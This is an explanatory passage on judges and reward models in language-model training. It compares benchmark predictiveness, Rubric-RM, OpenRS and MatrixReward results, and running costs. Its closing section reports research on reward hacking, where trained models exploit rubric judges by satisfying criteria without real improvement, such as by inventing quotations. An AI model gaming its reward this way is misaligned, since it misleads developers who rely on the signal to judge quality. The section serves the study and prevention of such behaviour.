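Developers use a judge either to pick the best of several responses or to train a model, and researchers can check whether benchmark scores predict how well the judge works for each use. They can measure the quality of the judge's best-of-n picks, or train copies of the same model with different judges and compare the trained models. Training is the harder test because the model changes in response to the judge's verdicts and may start to write responses unlike any in the benchmark.

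### What benchmark scores predict

Malik and colleagues ran both tests for RewardBench 2. In the first, the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, which covered maths, code, factual questions and instruction-following. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores on the Factuality subset predicted this quality best. Part of the high correlation comes from the wide range of models, as with the correlations between benchmarks.

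RewardBench 2 was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO training on comparable preference data raised that to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level with every reasonably good reward model, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide some differences, because a run that peaks early and then deteriorates is still scored at its peak.

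The match between the reward model and the model being trained mattered more than the benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family, even if it had a top benchmark score. One such mismatch paired a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct with the Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks, but their PPO runs did not include a rubric-guided pairwise judge.

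In 2024, Frick and colleagues compared PPE scores with training results. They used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses, so their test did not cover training in which the model keeps writing new responses for the judge to evaluate.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that case with language-model judges in *R-Align*. They trained Qwen3-8B once with an untrained Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B, the reasoning judge from the previous section. The two judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

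Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, it rejected the reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They also calculated a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the verdict is correct and the reasons pass this check. Across seven judges, this score predicted the trained models' results far better than accuracy did. The last two columns of the table repeat this analysis without RRM-32B, using the published scores of the other six judges.

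| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of accuracy's weakness as a predictor comes from one judge, RRM-32B. It is the only one of the seven not built on Qwen3, the family of the model being trained, so the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found could explain part of its failure. Without RRM-32B, fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but six judges are very few for a correlation.

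The better evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who trained judges on the same data with different rewards. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the model trained with it scored 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 reached with the same judge before training. When the judge also had to give acceptable reasons, the model scored 59.7. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the model scored 59.4 when the judge was rewarded for verdicts alone and 61.7 when it also had to give acceptable reasons.

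*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models judge by an individual user's preferences, reports much lower correlations. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-n results and 0.37 with their PPO results. For two older personalised test sets, the correlations were 0.14 or less. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six models were ranked, and with so few models even 0.37 could easily be chance.

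### Training with Rubric-RM's preferences

Tianci Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM to choose preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on preferences from a Skywork scorer and from RLCF, a method that checks each response against a list of requirements for its prompt. IFEval and InfoBench test instruction-following. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares the trained model's responses with those of another model. The controlled versions correct for formatting or length.

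| Test | Before training | Skywork | RLCF | Rubric-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| InfoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 52.9 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 | 47.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 41.3 |

Rubric-RM averages 48.6 over the last four rows and Skywork averages 47.9, but each scores higher on two of the four. On Arena-Hard, Rubric-RM leads Skywork by 2.8 points with style control and trails it by 2.2 without. On AlpacaEval, its lead disappears once the test corrects for length. On InfoBench, Rubric-RM trails both RLCF and another scorer, ArmoRM, which reaches 83.5.

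The IFEval result is more convincing. Training with either scorer lowered the score from 77.3 to 76.0, while training with Rubric-RM raised it to 79.5. Training with Rubric-RM also led to the highest score on IFBench, with 30.3 against 28.2 for RLCF. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, it led with 53.6 against 51.7 for the next-best method. Liu and colleagues report no Skywork result for IFBench or WildBench.

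These comparisons aren't fully controlled, because Liu and colleagues copied most of the baseline scores from earlier papers. When they evaluated the released RLCF model on InfoBench themselves, it scored 81.5 instead of the published 84.1. The 2.6-point difference is larger than several of the leads in the table, including the 0.7-point lead over Skywork, and using the lower score would put Rubric-RM ahead of RLCF on InfoBench.

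On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model scored 21.6 before training. It scored 22.5 after training with ArmoRM, 22.7 with RM-R1-7B and 23.8 with a version of Rubric-RM trained on scientific and medical data. RM-R1 had no such specialised training, so some of Rubric-RM's 1.1-point lead over it may come from the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Rubric-RM mainly on fixed preference data, and that its effect in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new responses, is still an open question.

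### Reinforcement learning with OpenRS

Jia and colleagues trained an in-house model with 235 billion parameters three times on the same data, changing only the source of the reward. The reward came from a scalar reward model in one run, the pointwise version of OpenRS in another, and the full pairwise system in the third.

| Test | Scalar reward model | Pointwise OpenRS | Pairwise OpenRS | Pairwise minus scalar |
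|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 | +0.7 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 | +4.2 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 | −1.0 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 | +10.6 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 | +0.2 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 | +2.9 |

Most of the pairwise run's lead over the scalar run comes from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model grades creative writing. It accounts for 10.6 of the 14.7 points in total difference across the five benchmarks. Without it, the pairwise run averages 75.6 and the scalar run 74.6, so the lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0, and the pointwise version falls just below the scalar model. A model trained for days with rewards from a careful judge may learn that judge's standards and become a better grader without improving much at other tasks.

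Most of the remaining gain comes from IFScale, which tests whether a model can follow many instructions at once. OpenRS's program-run checks could explain part of this gain too, if the scalar run lacked them. Jia and colleagues report only one run of each kind, so differences of a point or less, as on IFEval and EQ-Bench, may be noise.

### One reference response, or every pair

Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each response, but Zijun Liu and colleagues point out that a pairwise judge can hardly rate a single response. GRPO, the training method described earlier, uses a group of G responses to the same prompt. Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight responses.

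Jia and colleagues avoid this with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, a method from their earlier work on creative writing. It picks one response from the group at random as the reference and compares each of the others with it. A group of eight responses then needs seven comparisons, or fourteen if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Suppose there are four responses and B is the reference. OpenRS gives A a score of 0.8 against B, C a score of −0.5 and D a score of 0.2, and B itself counts as 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.47. GRPO's formula turns these scores into advantages of about 1.45 for A, 0.16 for D, −0.27 for B and −1.34 for C, so training makes A much more likely and C much less likely. (The scores are invented.)

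The saving has two drawbacks. A and D are never compared directly, and their scores may rest on different criteria. Also, if the reference B happens to be so bad that the other three all score close to 2, their rewards hardly differ, and information about their relative quality is lost.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge compare every pair of responses in a group of eight, separately on each criterion. A language model writes three to five weighted criteria for each prompt before training. Each response gets a win rate on each criterion, with a tie counting as half a win. A response that beats five of the other seven, ties with one and loses to one has a win rate of 5.5/7, or 0.79.

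The method then adjusts the weights. A criterion counts for more if the win rates on it are spread out, and for less if it ranks the responses in much the same way as another criterion. The best and worst values in the group on each criterion form two imaginary responses, one ideal and one worst. The reward for a real response is:

reward = distance to worst / (distance to ideal + distance to worst)

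A response at a distance of 0.1 from the ideal and 0.3 from the worst gets 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.75. A response that follows the required answer format also gets a small fixed bonus.

Zihan Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with several alternatives, and averaged the results over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench and WritingBench.

| Source of the reward | Average score | Judge calls per group | Judge tokens in training (billions) |
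|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward, one criterion per call | 63.0 | 112 | 2.00 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 62.2 | 28 | 0.52 |
| RRC-SCR, a rival pairwise method | 61.8 | 28 | 0.58 |
| DAPO, each response scored alone | 56.1 | 8 | 0.07 |

Asking about all the criteria in one call lowers the score by 0.8 points but uses 74% fewer tokens. When the reward was a plain weighted average of the same win rates, the model scored 59.8, lower than with RRC-SCR. On an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MatrixReward scored 49.8, RRC-SCR 48.0 and DAPO 39.9.

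The large lead over DAPO calls for caution because the same Qwen model supplied the rewards and graded the tests. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 62% of that lead, and its pairwise format favors a model trained on this judge's pairwise preferences. The lead is only 0.8 points on WildBench and 2.0 on WritingBench. Zihan Shen and colleagues did not include OpenRS or a trained scorer, so their results don't show whether comparing every pair is worth the extra computation over using a single reference.

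### Running time

Tianci Liu and colleagues timed seven judges on the same 100 prompts from RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Seconds for 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 26 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 131 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek | 171 |
| RRM-7B | 203 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen | 260 |
| RM-R1-14B, Qwen | 323 |
| RM-R1-14B, DeepSeek | 382 |

Rubric-RM runs two models but still takes less time than every reasoning judge except JudgeLRM, because its rubric and judgment are fairly short. Running time seems to depend mostly on output length. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), Rubric-RM-8B and a judge that reasons in a compressed form differed by only 1.7% in running time when both had to generate exactly 50 steps.

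The timings include no scalar reward model, but the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues cites a measurement of 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples for a scorer. At that rate, 100 samples would take about two seconds, roughly one-seventieth of Rubric-RM's time. This estimate is rough because the hardware and text lengths probably differed. In the same measurement, a judge that writes out its evaluation took 92.5 seconds per 1,000 samples, only five times as long. The gap can be much wider for a reasoning judge, since RM-R1 writes about 900 tokens per judgment on RewardBench.

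A developer can make Rubric-RM faster by storing each prompt's rubric and reusing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the measured total is split evenly, with 0.65 seconds for writing a rubric and 0.65 seconds for judging a pair. A knockout among sixteen responses has fifteen comparisons, which would take 19.5 seconds with a new rubric each time, or 10.4 seconds (0.65 + 15 × 0.65) with a stored one. The saving can't exceed the time spent writing rubrics.

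In the OpenRS training run, the judge ran on 128 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Scoring took 1,280 seconds of each training step, or 45%, compared with 931 seconds for the model being trained to write its responses. Over 149 steps, scoring took about 53 hours. Jia and colleagues write that OpenRS adds only a small overhead compared with a scalar reward model, since most judge calls can run while the model is still writing. But the four parts of their time breakdown add up to the full length of a step, so the scoring time they list seems to be in addition to the writing time.

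Chen and colleagues suggest a similar overlap for RM-R1, in which the model starts writing the next batch while the judge scores the current one. If writing and judging each take ten minutes, a step takes about ten minutes instead of twenty, but it still needs the hardware for both jobs.

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose using a scorer to rank all the responses, then a slower judge to compare only the top few or the uncertain cases. For sixteen responses, the scorer could keep the best four, and a knockout among those would take three comparisons instead of the fifteen needed for all sixteen. But the slower judge can't recover a good response that the scorer has already dropped.

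### Do models learn to exploit rubrics?

A model in training can learn to raise its reward without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), cited in *RubricArmor* (2026), found that training against a scorer helps only up to a point. After that, the responses score lower and lower on a second reward model that stands in for true quality.

A model trained with rubrics can exploit a judge that misapplies a criterion or a rubric that omits something important. Under the carbon-capture rubric, for example, the model could learn to invent quotations.

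*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of the second problem. Three leading models compared a model's responses before and after it was trained on medical prompts with a strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. If both figures cover the same prompts, the verdict flipped on at least 64% of them. The judges were equally capable with and without the rubric, so poor checking can't explain the difference. However, the verdicts without the rubric also come from language models, and doctors might disagree with them.

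*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the first problem by grading the same responses with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the training judge accepts nine while the stronger judge accepts only six of those nine. The scores are then 0.9 and 0.6. If the gap grows during training, this suggests that the model is learning to satisfy the training judge specifically. MatrixReward uses the same judge for training and evaluation, so its evaluation can't reveal such a gap.

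In ordinary training, several biases act at once and are hard to separate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants a known bias in a rubric judge and tracks when the model starts to exploit it. The paper reproduces this exploitation reliably, so written criteria alone don't prevent it.

The OpenRS run did better on outside tests than the run with a scalar reward model, which would be unlikely if the model had mostly learned to game its judge. But Jia and colleagues didn't compare the judge's scores with those of an independent judge, and they leave systematic attacks on the rubrics to future work. They also report, as progress, that the trained model became more emotional and more willing to take a stance. Their guideline rewards empathy and surprise, so the model may just have learned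 what the guideline asks for. The model's score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point.

In Malik and colleagues' runs, well-matched scalar reward models raised the Tulu model's average score by about six points. In Lai and colleagues' test, the model that deteriorated was trained with RRM-32B, which is neither a scalar reward model nor a rubric-guided judge.

The remedies differ for scorers and rubrics. Developers can use an ensemble of scorers, since a trick that fools one may not fool the rest. For rubrics, *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step. Leaving out criteria can make a fixed checklist harder to game, but the model still isn't penalised for faults that no criterion covers.
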